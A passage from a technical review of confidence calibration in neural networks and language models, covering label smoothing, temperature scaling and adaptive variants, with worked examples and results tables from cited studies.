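| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 ($\alpha$ = 0.05) |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 ($\alpha$ = 0.1) |
| Transformer, English to German | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 ($\alpha$ = 0.1) |

Smoothing removed most of the error, but temperature scaling did slightly better each time. Later work found much the same. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) reported that ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 were as well calibrated as smoothed ones, or better, once both had a fitted temperature. Minderer and colleagues found that smoothed networks had the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but recommended training without smoothing and rescaling afterwards. They also noted that an underconfident network can appear better calibrated on distorted images, because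 the distortion pushes it towards overconfidence and the two errors cancel.

The translation model shows that a lower ECE need not mean better probabilities. Smoothing improved calibration and translation quality, but the smoothed model had a higher log loss than the ordinary model at every temperature Müller and colleagues tried. The smoothed model therefore had more loss that temperature scaling cannot remove. This may be refinement error, or a kind of miscalibration that a single temperature cannot correct.

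Smoothing can also remove information from the logits. It encourages a network to give all the wrong labels the same logit, so the logits no longer show how much a particular picture of a poodle resembles other animals. Müller and colleagues measured this effect by training small "student" networks to imitate larger "teachers" on handwritten digits. A teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error rate than one trained with dropout, another method against overfitting (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher error rate than the other teacher's student (0.91% against 0.74%).

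### Why the ranking gets worse

A perfectly fitted smoothed model would rank its answers in the same order as the true probabilities, because the best prediction always increases with $q$. In practice, smoothing makes the order worse. This matters for selective classification, where a system rejects its least confident predictions and so depends only on the order of the confidences. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trace the worse ordering to the gradient of the loss with respect to each logit.

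For a label with true probability $q_k$ and predicted probability $p_k$, the slopes are

$$\text{ordinary: } p_k - q_k, \qquad \text{smoothed: } p_k - (1-\alpha)q_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Smoothing therefore adds $\alpha(q_k - 1/K)$ to the slope. Training moves each logit against its slope, so a positive addition pushes the logit down. For the predicted label, $q_k is the probability that the prediction is right, so smoothing pushes the top logit down more when the prediction is more likely to be right.

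In the earlier example, two groups of answers all have 0.9 confidence, but one group is 95% right and the other is 45% right. With four labels and $\alpha = 0.1$, smoothing adds 0.07 to the slope for the first group and 0.02 for the second. A useful correction would instead lower the second group's confidence more. On a single training example, if the prediction is right, smoothing adds 0.075 to the slope for the top logit, which pushes that logit down. If the prediction is wrong, smoothing subtracts 0.025 from that slope, which pushes the top logit up, and adds 0.075 to the slope for the correct label's logit, which pushes it down.

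This calculation explains the direction of the effect but does not prove that the final ranking will be worse. The slopes apply to one moment in training, and a model that eventually fitted every example equally well would recover the correct order. Xia and colleagues argue that real models fit some inputs much better than others. They tested a consequence of this explanation on a ResNet-50 image classifier. Among new images with the same softmax confidence, the smoothed network's top logit was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, while in the ordinary network the two were about equal.

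### More errors among the most confident predictions

Xia and colleagues trained two image classifiers on ImageNet and a third network to label every pixel of street scenes, varying only the amount of smoothing. Smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate across all predictions. But when the least confident predictions were rejected, the smoothed networks did worse than the unsmoothed ones, and more smoothing made them worse still. When at most 1% of accepted ImageNet predictions could be wrong, the smoothed networks could accept almost none. In one street scene, the smoothed and unsmoothed networks both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed one ranked that mistake among its most confident predictions.

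They then mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 drawings of the same classes. The networks had not trained on the drawings. The table covers the tenth of these images (9,088) on which each network was most confident.

| Smoothing | ResNet-50, photographs wrong | ResNet-50, drawings wrong | ResNet-50, error rate | Vision transformer, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 74 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
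| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

Label smoothing of 0.1 nearly tripled the number of confident wrong answers in ResNet-50 and doubled it in the vision transformer, if "confident" means near the top of the model's own confidence range. A fixed threshold could hide this increase because smoothing also lowers confidence values. At a threshold of 0.95, a smoothed network might have almost no confident errors because almost none of its predictions reach the threshold.

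There is little evidence on text. Xia and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of language network, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Smoothing lowered its overall error rate but raised the error rate among its most confident predictions. They used $\alpha = 0.6$, much higher than usual, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect is at 0.1.

### Recovering the order

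The difference in top logits between right and wrong predictions also offers a way to repair the ranking. Logit normalisation, which Luís Felipe Cattelan and Danilo Silva proposed, replaces the softmax confidence with

$$\frac{\max_k (z_k - \bar z)}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}},$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean logit and $p$ is a whole number chosen on validation data. When the leading logits rise together above the rest, softmax confidence rises too, but this score can fall.

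Suppose a network with 1,000 classes produces top logits of 10 and 9 for one image and 12 and 11 for another, with all other logits at zero. Softmax gives the second image slightly more confidence, 0.73 against 0.71. With $p = 5$, the normalised score gives it slightly less, 0.905 against 0.911. In a smoothed network, higher logits are more often a sign of error, so the normalised score ranks the two images better.

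On ImageNet, normalisation hardly changed the ordinary networks and brought the smoothed ones close to them. It did not fix every case; in one street scene, a large mislabelled area kept its high rank. The normalised score is also not a probability, so a user who needs a probability has to fit a separate mapping from scores to accuracy.

### Smoothing in instruction tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, predicting each token is a classification problem with the whole vocabulary as its labels. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned three open models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing of 0.1. The table gives the ECE on MMLU without smoothing, then with it.

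| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134, 0.094 | 0.096, 0.028 | 0.071, 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113, 0.073 | 0.050, 0.012 | 0.038, 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343, 0.125 | 0.341, 0.020 | 0.353, 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the ECE in all nine cases and changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. It also lowered the ECE on two other multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. (On HellaSwag, the figures for Mistral and Gemma after Alpaca tuning agree in every digit, so one set is probably a copying error.)

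The softened targets cannot explain these gains directly. At the minimum of the smoothed loss, a prediction is at most 0.1 below the true probability, yet Gemma's ECE fell by more than 0.3 on two datasets. Smoothing also spreads its 0.1 over all 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary, about 0.0000004 each, so two answer letters with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 keep almost exactly that ratio. Smoothing more likely improves calibration by restraining the logits during tuning. Huang and colleagues show that the term it adds to the loss is close to a penalty on the average distance between the top logit and the others.

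Label smoothing also uses a lot of memory, because the smoothing term depends on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. In a test with 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, a standard implementation used 28,000 megabytes to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues wrote an implementation that used 1,164 megabytes and ran faster.

### Small models with large vocabularies

When Huang and colleagues tuned three sizes of Llama 3 on the same data, label smoothing clearly improved the 8-billion-parameter model but had much less effect on the 3-billion and 1-billion models. The researchers suggest that a small model with a large vocabulary cannot become very confident in the first place.

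A language model computes its logits by multiplying a list of $D$ numbers, its hidden state, by a matrix with one column per token. If every number in the hidden state is at most $\sigma_h$ in size and the matrix can stretch a vector by at most $\sigma_C$, the length of the logit vector is at most $\rho\sqrt D$, with $\rho = \sigma_C\sigma_h$. Within that limit, entropy is lowest when one token has a high logit and all the others share the same low one. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the top token's probability is then

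$$\frac{1}{1+(V-1)\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \exp\!\left(-\rho\sqrt{\frac{DV}{V-1}}\right),$$

and the lowest reachable entropy is

$$\ln\bigl(1+(V-1)\gamma\bigr) + \frac{\rho\gamma\sqrt{DV(V-1)}}{1+(V-1)\gamma}.$$

With $\rho$ set to 1/3 purely for illustration, the highest reachable probabilities are:

| Hidden size | 32,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.573 | 0.144 |
| 2,048 | 0.991 | 0.933 |
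| 4,096 | 0.99998 | 0.9999 |

The entropy floor rises with vocabulary size and falls with hidden state size. Label smoothing can correct only overconfidence, so it is of little use for a model that cannot become overconfident.

Huang and colleagues argue that two changes to the logits can restore the benefit. The first is dividing the logits by a temperature below 1, which enlarges them and lowers the floor. The second is logit capping, which squeezes the logits smoothly into a fixed range and, they argue, has a similar effect. Their evidence is that smoothing changed Gemma 2 2B, which caps its logits, much more than it changed the older Gemma 2B.

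The case for capping is weak. The two Gemma models differ in other ways, and Huang and colleagues did not train one model with capping on and off. Their theorem also counts against it, since for given weights capping can only shrink the logits, which raises the floor. $\rho$ is also not fixed, because a small model can compensate by learning larger weights. Gemma 2 2B has a hidden size of only 2,304 and a vocabulary of 256,000, yet without smoothing it was by far the most overconfident of the three models on MMLU. Both remedies restore the benefit of smoothing by first making overconfidence possible again, which does not help a model that was well calibrated without them.

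### Calibration across languages

Instruction data are mostly in a few widely used languages, so tuning could affect calibration differently in other languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GlobalMMLU, which has the same questions in 42 languages. It computed confidence by rescaling the probabilities of the answer options. The table gives the average ECE of each base model, then of its tuned versions without and with label smoothing of 0.1.

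| Model | Base | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.242, 0.170 | 0.185, 0.043 | 0.317, 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.192, 0.159 | 0.066, 0.046 | 0.053, 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.162, 0.131 | 0.073, 0.038 | 0.071, 0.032 |

Tuning raised the average ECE in all nine cases. Label smoothing lowered it in all nine, but after Alpaca tuning it removed only about a fifth to two fifths of the increase. In Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data, tuning made models more confident without making them more accurate. But ECE sometimes rose more in English than in such languages. After OpenHermes tuning, Gemma's ECE rose by 0.279 in English and by 0.116 in Amharic.

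A second test, MMLU-ProX, covers 29 languages with up to ten options per question. There, tuning lowered Mistral's ECE on two of the three datasets, from 0.150 to about 0.13. These figures may be unreliable because some of the results for this test are inconsistent. The base Llama model had an average entropy of 0.391 bits, which implies an average confidence of at least 0.76. Its accuracy was 19%, so its ECE should have been at least 0.57, but the reported value is 0.143.

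Smoothing did not help in every language. For Mistral tuned on Alpaca, smoothing of 0.1 raised the ECE in Amharic from 0.144 to 0.204, and smoothing of 0.2 raised it to 0.321. In English, smoothing of 0.1 lowered the same model's ECE from 0.234 to 0.158, but 0.2 brought no further improvement and cut accuracy from 55.1% to 46.9%. Developers therefore have to choose the amount by testing, ideally in each language that matters.

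### The same discount for every example

Neither study of language models measured AUROC or error rates among the most confident answers, so how much smoothing harms the models' ranking of answers by confidence is unknown. The slope calculation gives a reason to expect some harm, because it applies to any classifier trained with cross-entropy, including one that chooses among tokens.

*On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) describes label smoothing as a method that only reduces the confidence of all predictions. The amount of smoothing depends on $\alpha$ and the number of labels, not on whether an example is ambiguous or whether the model knows the subject. Smoothing can therefore correct a model that is too confident on average, if the amount suits the model and the data, but it adds no information about which answers are likely to be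 wrong.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compared smoothed targets with targets that do carry such information, the spread of labels that different annotators gave each item. The table divides the items into thirds by annotator disagreement and gives the divergence between the model's predictions and the annotators' labels.

| Training targets | Least disagreement | Middle third | Most disagreement |
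|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed labels, $\alpha$ = 0.3 | about 0.177 | about 0.177 | about 0.177 |
| Annotators' label distribution | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Label smoothing helped on the ambiguous items and hurt on the clear ones. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.487 with one label per item, and ranged from 0.446 to 0.489 across smoothing levels.

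## What temperature scaling changes and what it leaves

Temperature scaling divides all of a trained model's logits by one number $T$ before the softmax, whereas label smoothing is applied during training. Raising $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and they approach equality as $T$ grows without limit. Lowering $T$ below 1 moves them apart, and the top option's probability approaches 1 as $T$ approaches zero.

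*The Well-Tempered Classifier* traces the temperature scaling formula to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$ to test forecasts of events with two outcomes. A value of 1 was consistent with calibration, and a value below 1 meant the forecast probabilities varied too much. Guo and colleagues recommended the method for neural networks in 2017, and scikit-learn now includes it.

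### Fitting the temperature

A developer sets aside $n$ labelled examples that the model has not trained on, runs the model on each one and saves the logits. The developer then looks for the temperature with the lowest average cross-entropy,

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{e^{z_{i,y_i}/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}/T}},$$

where $z_{ik}$ is the logit of option $k$ on example $i$ and $y_i$ is the correct option. From then on, the system divides all logits by that $T$. If only the probabilities are available, raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling gives the same result. At $T = 2$, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25.

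At the best temperature the slope of the loss is zero. This happens when the average cross-entropy on the held-out examples equals the average entropy of the scaled predictions, which is the same kind of equality that Cao tested on generated text. With two options the condition has a simpler form:

$$\sum_i d_i\,(p_i - c_i) = 0.$$

Here $d_i$ is the logit lead of the chosen answer, $p_i$ is its scaled confidence, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The gap between confidence and correctness, weighted by lead, therefore averages to zero. If all leads are equal, confidence equals accuracy. For the earlier network with a lead of 5 and one error in ten, the temperature is $T = 5/\ln 9 \approx 2.3$, which lowers confidence from 0.993 to 0.9.

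The loss is convex in $1/T$, so the best temperature is easy to find. There is a single best value if the held-out set contains at least one mistake and the model does better than uniform guessing. If the set contains no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so fitting $T$ on a small set that happens to have no errors would make an overconfident model more overconfident. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* suggests forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a mild penalty.

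Minimising cross-entropy a second time helps because this fit uses new examples and has only one adjustable number, so it can hardly overfit.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* formalizes two senses in which temperature scaling also changes the predictions as little as possible. First, among all predictions with a given entropy, the scaled ones are closest to the originals in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Second, temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of the logits that never changes the top option. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix, is more flexible but can change the model's answers.

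### The same answers, in almost the same order

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number. This preserves the order of the options, so a model that picks the top option gives the same answers at every temperature, including the wrong ones.

With two options, temperature scaling cannot change the order of the answers by confidence, because confidence is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, which always rises with the top option's logit lead $d$. AUROC and the error rate among the most confident tenth of answers therefore stay the same. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes that the refinement error also stays the same for this reason.

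With more options, the order can change. If $d_j$ is the top option's lead over rival $j$, its confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}},$$

so the number of rivals matters as well as the size of the leads.

| Top option | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leads one rival by 1 | 0.73 | 0.966 |
| Leads ten rivals by 2 each | 0.42 | 0.987 |

The two answers swap places at $T = 1/\ln 10$, or about 0.43. Temperature scaling moves an overconfident model through the table from right to left. If the two answers have leads of 3.3 and 6.7, their unscaled confidences are 0.966 and 0.987, and a temperature of 3.3 changes them to 0.73 and 0.42. A higher temperature thus moves answers with many weak rivals down the ranking. The new order may be better or worse, because the temperature is not fitted to improve the ranking. Two answers never swap if they have the same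 number of rivals and one has the larger lead over each corresponding rival, because that answer has the higher confidence at every temperature.

Temperature scaling can reduce the number of wrong answers above a fixed confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a wrong answer whose confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.75 no longer counts as confident. But a user who wants to keep acting on the same number of answers must lower the threshold, and when each question has two options, this brings back the same errors. Even if scaling calibrated the model perfectly, one in ten answers given with a confidence of 0.9 would be wrong.

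### Easy items and hard items

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard two-option questions. On the easy ones, its confidence is 0.80 and it gets 95% right. On the hard ones, its confidence is 0.95 and it gets 60% right. The chosen option's logit exceeds the other's by 1.39 on easy questions and 2.94 on hard ones, and the best temperature is about 2.65.

| Correction | Confidence, easy | Confidence, hard | Mean gap | Log loss | AUROC |
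|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.250 | 0.761 | 0.249 |
| Temperature of 2.65 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.237 | 0.610 | 0.249 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0 | 0.533 | 0.500 |
| Best possible remapping | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.436 | 0.751 |

The fitted temperature lowers the log loss considerably but hardly reduces the mean gap between confidence and accuracy. It makes the hard items less overconfident, but it makes the easy items, which were already underconfident, even more underconfident. At this temperature, the two gaps are equal when each is multiplied by the lead for its items (0.15 × 2.94 for the hard items and 0.32 × 1.39 for the easy ones). Average confidence goes from 10 points above accuracy to about 8.5 points below it. No other temperature would reduce the mean gap much further, since the lowest it can reach is 0.199.

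The hard items still rank higher, so a user who acts on the more confident half of the answers is wrong 40% of the time before and after scaling. Isotonic regression cannot reverse the order either, but it can merge the two groups, which gives perfect calibration and no ranking. Only a remapping that assigns 0.80 a higher value than it assigns 0.95 would make confidence useful here.

### Classes that overlap

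A network can also fit its training labels in a way that leaves it miscalibrated at any temperature. Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove this for overlapping classes in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*. In their simplest case, each of $k$ classes is spread evenly over an interval of length 1 on a line. The intervals partly overlap in pairs, with wide gaps between pairs. An input in an overlap is equally likely to belong to either class.

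The theorem concerns networks that have fitted every training label. The correct label's logit must exceed every other logit by more than $\ln k$, and the other logits must lie within a constant distance of one another. The logit of a training example's label must also stay nearly the same close to that example. Near a training example of class A, in the region where classes A and B overlap, such a network gives A a high probability and B about as low a probability as classes that never occur there, even though half of the new inputs near that example belong to B.

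Temperature scaling can lower the probability of A, but it spreads the removed probability over all the other classes. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, the true label is equally likely to be A or B, and every class except A has the same logit. The best temperature for these inputs gives A a probability of one half and B only 0.0005. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is then $\tfrac12 \ln 999$, or 3.45, compared with $\ln 500$, or 6.21, for a uniform guess over all the classes.

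Chidambaram and Ge's lower limit on this error grows in proportion to

$$\left(1-\alpha-\tfrac1k\right)\ln k,$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the share of each interval that lies in the overlap. They conclude that with many classes the scaled network is asymptotically no better than random. This is a statement about how fast the error grows. In the example with 1,000 classes, the scaled network's error is still only a little over half that of a uniform guess. The proof chooses $T$ with full knowledge of the true probabilities, so more held-out data would not help. The logits simply contain no record of which rival is plausible.

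Not every trained network meets these conditions, though a large gap between the top two logits is common on training examples. In Chidambaram and Ge's ResNeXt-50 classifiers for CIFAR-10, the top logit on training images averaged 14.6 and the second 0.4. They also prove that a version of Mixup, which trains a network on blends of examples with their labels blended in the same proportions, can keep the error below a constant regardless of the number of classes.

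Their experiments are much weaker evidence. For two heavily overlapping bell-shaped classes, they report a test log loss of 4.30 after temperature scaling and 0.82 with Mixup. But a very high temperature gives each class a probability of about 0.5 and a log loss of about 0.69, so a well-fitted temperature could not have produced 4.30. Similarly, they report 5.95 for temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, although a uniform guess scores 2.30. The fitting failed in both cases, so these comparisons don't show how well the best temperature would have done.

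### Content moderation and causal questions

Recent tests on language models show that calibration can improve a great deal while the errors remain unchanged. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six open models whether to flag about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety tests. Confidence was the probability of the chosen option letter, rescaled so that the probabilities of the two letters summed to 1. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

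| Model | Fitted $T$ | ECE before and after | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.9 | 0.125, 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.2 | 0.169, 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.1 | 0.194, 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 0.198, 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.7 | 0.125, 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0 | 0.368, 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

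Temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Because there are only two options, scaling does not change the last two columns. OLMo 2 had one of the two lowest ECEs before scaling, but a quarter of the answers in its most confident half were wrong.

Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, and its temperature of 9.0 reduces a confidence of 0.95 to 0.58. The reduced confidence is close to the model's accuracy of 54%, but the model still flags the same harmless items. Before scaling, its ECE was 0.730 on harmless items and 0.030 on harmful ones. The temperature shrinks confidence in either verdict towards 0.5 by the same rule, so it cannot correct a bias towards one of them.

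In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open models whether one variable directly causes another and checked the answers against six published causal graphs. Exposure to a virus, for example, leads to a positive test only through infection, so that link is indirect. The models called 40.0% of indirect links direct, compared with 28.2% of pairs with neither an indirect nor a reversed link. Kumar and colleagues then rescaled the "Yes" and "No" logits of two models, which changed none of their verdicts. Higher temperatures lowered the calibration error and Brier score of Gemma 4 31B and had less effect on those of Qwen2.5 72B.

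AUROC barely changed in that experiment, as theory requires for two options. It was already low. Confidence from the logits had an average AUROC of 0.582 across the five larger models, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### When scaling raises the calibration error

Temperature scaling is fitted to minimise log loss, not ECE, so it can raise ECE while lowering log loss. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) had Qwen3.5 4B write a probability for each of three possible relations between two sentences. Temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.093 to 0.144, while Platt scaling, which also adds a fitted constant, lowered it to 0.007. Delaunay attributes temperature scaling's failure to the small number of distinct probabilities the model wrote.

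Temperature scaling can increase the mean gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model assigns 0.99 confidence to half of its answers and gets 92% of them right, and assigns 0.80 to the other half and gets 89% right. The mean gap is 0.08. The 0.99 should come down and the 0.80 should go up, but a single temperature has to lower both or raise both. The temperature that minimizes log loss, about 1.36, changes them to 0.967 and 0.734, and the mean gap rises to 0.10. Platt scaling can match both groups exactly, because its multiplier shrinks the difference between them and its added constant raises the lower one.

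This was the only such failure in Delaunay's comparison of 13 model set-ups on three datasets. In the other cases, scaling helped when the original confidence was poorly calibrated, including on medical triage questions where the models were underconfident and needed a temperature below 1. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Tomani, Cremers and Buettner, 2021) reports another failure, this time in image classification. Scaling with a single temperature raised the ECE of MobileNetV2, a small network, from 0.030 to 0.059 on ImageNet.

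### Disagreeing labels and shifting data

The best temperature also depends on how people labelled the held-out examples. If 60 of 100 annotators choose the same label and the dataset records only the majority, the fit treats that label as certain. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compares a temperature fitted to single labels with one fitted to the full spread of human judgments. It tests three image classifiers and three small language models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another.

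| Test data | Brier score lost by fitting to single labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, about 51 annotators each | 0.002 to 0.003 | about 89% for ResNet-50 |
| ChaosNLI, SNLI questions, 100 annotators each | 0.045 to 0.053 | 53% to 75% |
| ChaosNLI, MNLI questions, 100 annotators each | 0.074 to 0.134 | 50% to 53% |

The temperature fitted to human judgments was higher in every case, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48.

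Disagreement probably explains only part of the language results. On the MNLI questions, the single-label temperature left an ECE between 0.149 and 0.241 even against the majority labels, while the other temperature reached 0.041 to 0.054. If the type of label were the only problem, the single-label temperature should have given a low ECE against the majority labels. But Dogah fitted it on a separate validation set, and ChaosNLI concentrates on ambiguous questions, so a temperature that suited the validation questions was evidently too low for the ChaosNLI ones.

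This can happen whenever the data change after the fit. The earlier network, with a lead of 5 on every example, needs a temperature of 2.3 when 90% of its answers are right. If its accuracy on new data falls to 70% and its leads stay the same, its scaled confidence stays at 0.9, which is 20 points too high. Without scaling, it would be 29 points too high. The right temperature is now 5.9. Dogah cites Ovadia and others (2019), who found that calibration worsens when the data shift, even where accuracy partly holds up.

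Even within a single study, the same model can need different temperatures on different tests. Before scaling, OLMo 2 had an ECE of 0.039 on one of Hu's seven safety tests and 0.446 on another. In Delaunay's tests, Gemma 4 8B had an ECE of 0.286 on the sentence questions and 0.003 on triage, where it got 99.7% right. A temperature that corrected its confidence on the sentence questions would make its calibration worse on triage. A developer can refit $T$ in moments, but only with labelled examples from the new data, and a low ECE on the old data doesn't show whether a new fit is needed.

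### Scaling tokens and scaling answers

For a written answer, a developer can scale either the token probabilities or the confidence in the whole answer, with different results.

A developer can leave the generated text unchanged and adjust a single confidence score for each answer. The developer converts the score into a logit and fits a temperature using answers marked right or wrong. Because there are only two outcomes, dividing the logit by the temperature cannot change how the answers rank by confidence.

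The other option is to divide the logits of every token by $T$ as the model generates an answer. This preserves the most likely next token at each step, but it changes the probabilities of whole answers and can change which meaning is most common. Suppose one meaning has a single wording with probability 0.4, and another has three wordings with probability 0.2 each. At $T = 1$, the second meaning is more likely, with a total probability of 0.6. If each wording is one token, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, and the first meaning becomes more likely, with probability 0.57.

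A temperature fitted to tokens may also be wrong for answers. The average loss counts every token in a reply, and most tokens concern wording and grammar rather than the fact in question. If the model is well calibrated on those tokens but overconfident on the few that carry the answer, the fitted temperature stays close to 1 and leaves the answer overconfident.

In practice, a token temperature can still help. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted a token temperature for three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then sampled answers to short factual questions, grouped them by meaning and computed confidence in seven ways. They report that the fitted temperature improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers, compared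 with fixed temperatures used in earlier work. Separation can improve even though rescaling preserves the order of two fixed options, because sampling at a new temperature produces a new set of answers.

### A fitted temperature and a sampling temperature

Temperature scaling uses the same formula as the temperature setting that makes a chatbot's output more or less random. Users choose that setting by hand to suit their taste, without any labelled answers.

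Sampling temperature affects any confidence estimate based on agreement among samples. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 produces the first answer 84% of the time. Near zero, nearly all samples agree. Lowering the temperature adds no knowledge to the model, so an agreement rate means little unless the researcher also reports the sampling temperature.

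For a single prediction, a higher temperature always raises the entropy, unless all the options are tied. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* disputes the common claim that the same holds for the variety of a language model's output. Suppose a model starts a story 90% of the time, with 1,000 equally likely continuations, and gives one fixed refusal the other 10%. Its output has an entropy of 6.5 nats. At a temperature of 2, it refuses 25% of the time, and the entropy falls to 5.7 nats.

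### A temperature for each input

When a single temperature for all inputs is too coarse, a second small network can choose one for each input. Tomani and colleagues give such a network the ten largest logits, sorted by size, and train it to output a temperature that minimises the squared error of the scaled probabilities. All the options for one input share the same temperature, so the top answer never changes, but the ranking of inputs by confidence can change.

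This can fix the confidence even on the easy and hard items. A temperature of 0.47 for answers with a lead of 1.39 and 7.3 for answers with a lead of 2.94 would give the correct confidences of 0.95 and 0.60. But with two options, the probabilities depend only on the lead, so the method only remaps confidence. It could not separate the two groups in the earlier example, because all thousand answers had a confidence of 0.9. With more options, the logits contain extra information, such as how many other options have logits close to the highest.

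In *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps*, Zhan and Shen (2026) tested the method on different networks and found a much smaller gain than Tomani and colleagues had.

| Network and data | Source | ECE, unscaled | ECE, one temperature | ECE, one per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | Tomani and colleagues | 0.130 | 0.036 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Tomani and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
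| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | Tomani and colleagues | 0.030 | 0.059 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Zhan and Shen | 0.118 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Zhan and Shen | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

Zhan and Shen replace the temperature with a rising curve that can shrink the gaps between large logits by a different factor from the gaps between small ones. The curve for each input depends on that input's two largest probabilities. On CIFAR-100 this lowered the ECE to 0.019. Using the same curve for every input gave 0.025, so most of the improvement over a single temperature came from the curve's shape rather than from adapting it to each input.

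A comparison of CIFAR-100 images whose top logit lay between 10 and 11 motivates the adaptive part. The half with the smaller gap between the two largest probabilities was overconfident by 18.1 points, and the other half by 4.3. But the softmax already accounts for rival logits and tends to give the first half lower confidence. The comparison therefore shows that one curve for all top logits is too crude, but does not show that images with equal confidence differ in accuracy.

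### A temperature for each token

A language model's internal features contain more information than the logits computed from them. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, use these features to predict a separate temperature for each token. They designed the method for models trained with human feedback, whose calibration can suffer more on some inputs than on others. They fit it on ordinary instruction data and report calibration 10% to 50% better than with earlier correction methods on three language tests.

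When Lamb and colleagues judged confidence by meaning, they found instead that one fitted temperature did better than the per-token method. They argue that a flexible method lowers its training loss by fitting frequent filler words, while a single temperature has to suit the whole text. The two studies measured different kinds of confidence, so both results can be right.

*Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) compares ideal per-token temperatures with those predicted by trained networks. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them, which saves time when their probabilities agree. Choosing the ideal temperature for each token, with knowledge of the right result, would have brought a larger gain than moving from no scaling to one temperature per task. Choosing only between temperatures of 0 and 1 captured about 70% to 76% of the ideal gain.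 But every network trained to predict the temperature did about as well as a single global temperature, or slightly worse. The target was agreement with the larger model rather than correctness, so the result applies to confident errors only by analogy.

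## Confident errors that survive recalibration, and what can detect them

Temperature scaling changes a model's confidence but keeps all of its wrong answers, and on two-option questions it also keeps their ranking by confidence. A model may be confidently wrong because it learned a common misconception repeated in its training text, or because it lacks the fact and produces something plausible instead. It may also answer a question correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another.

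### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

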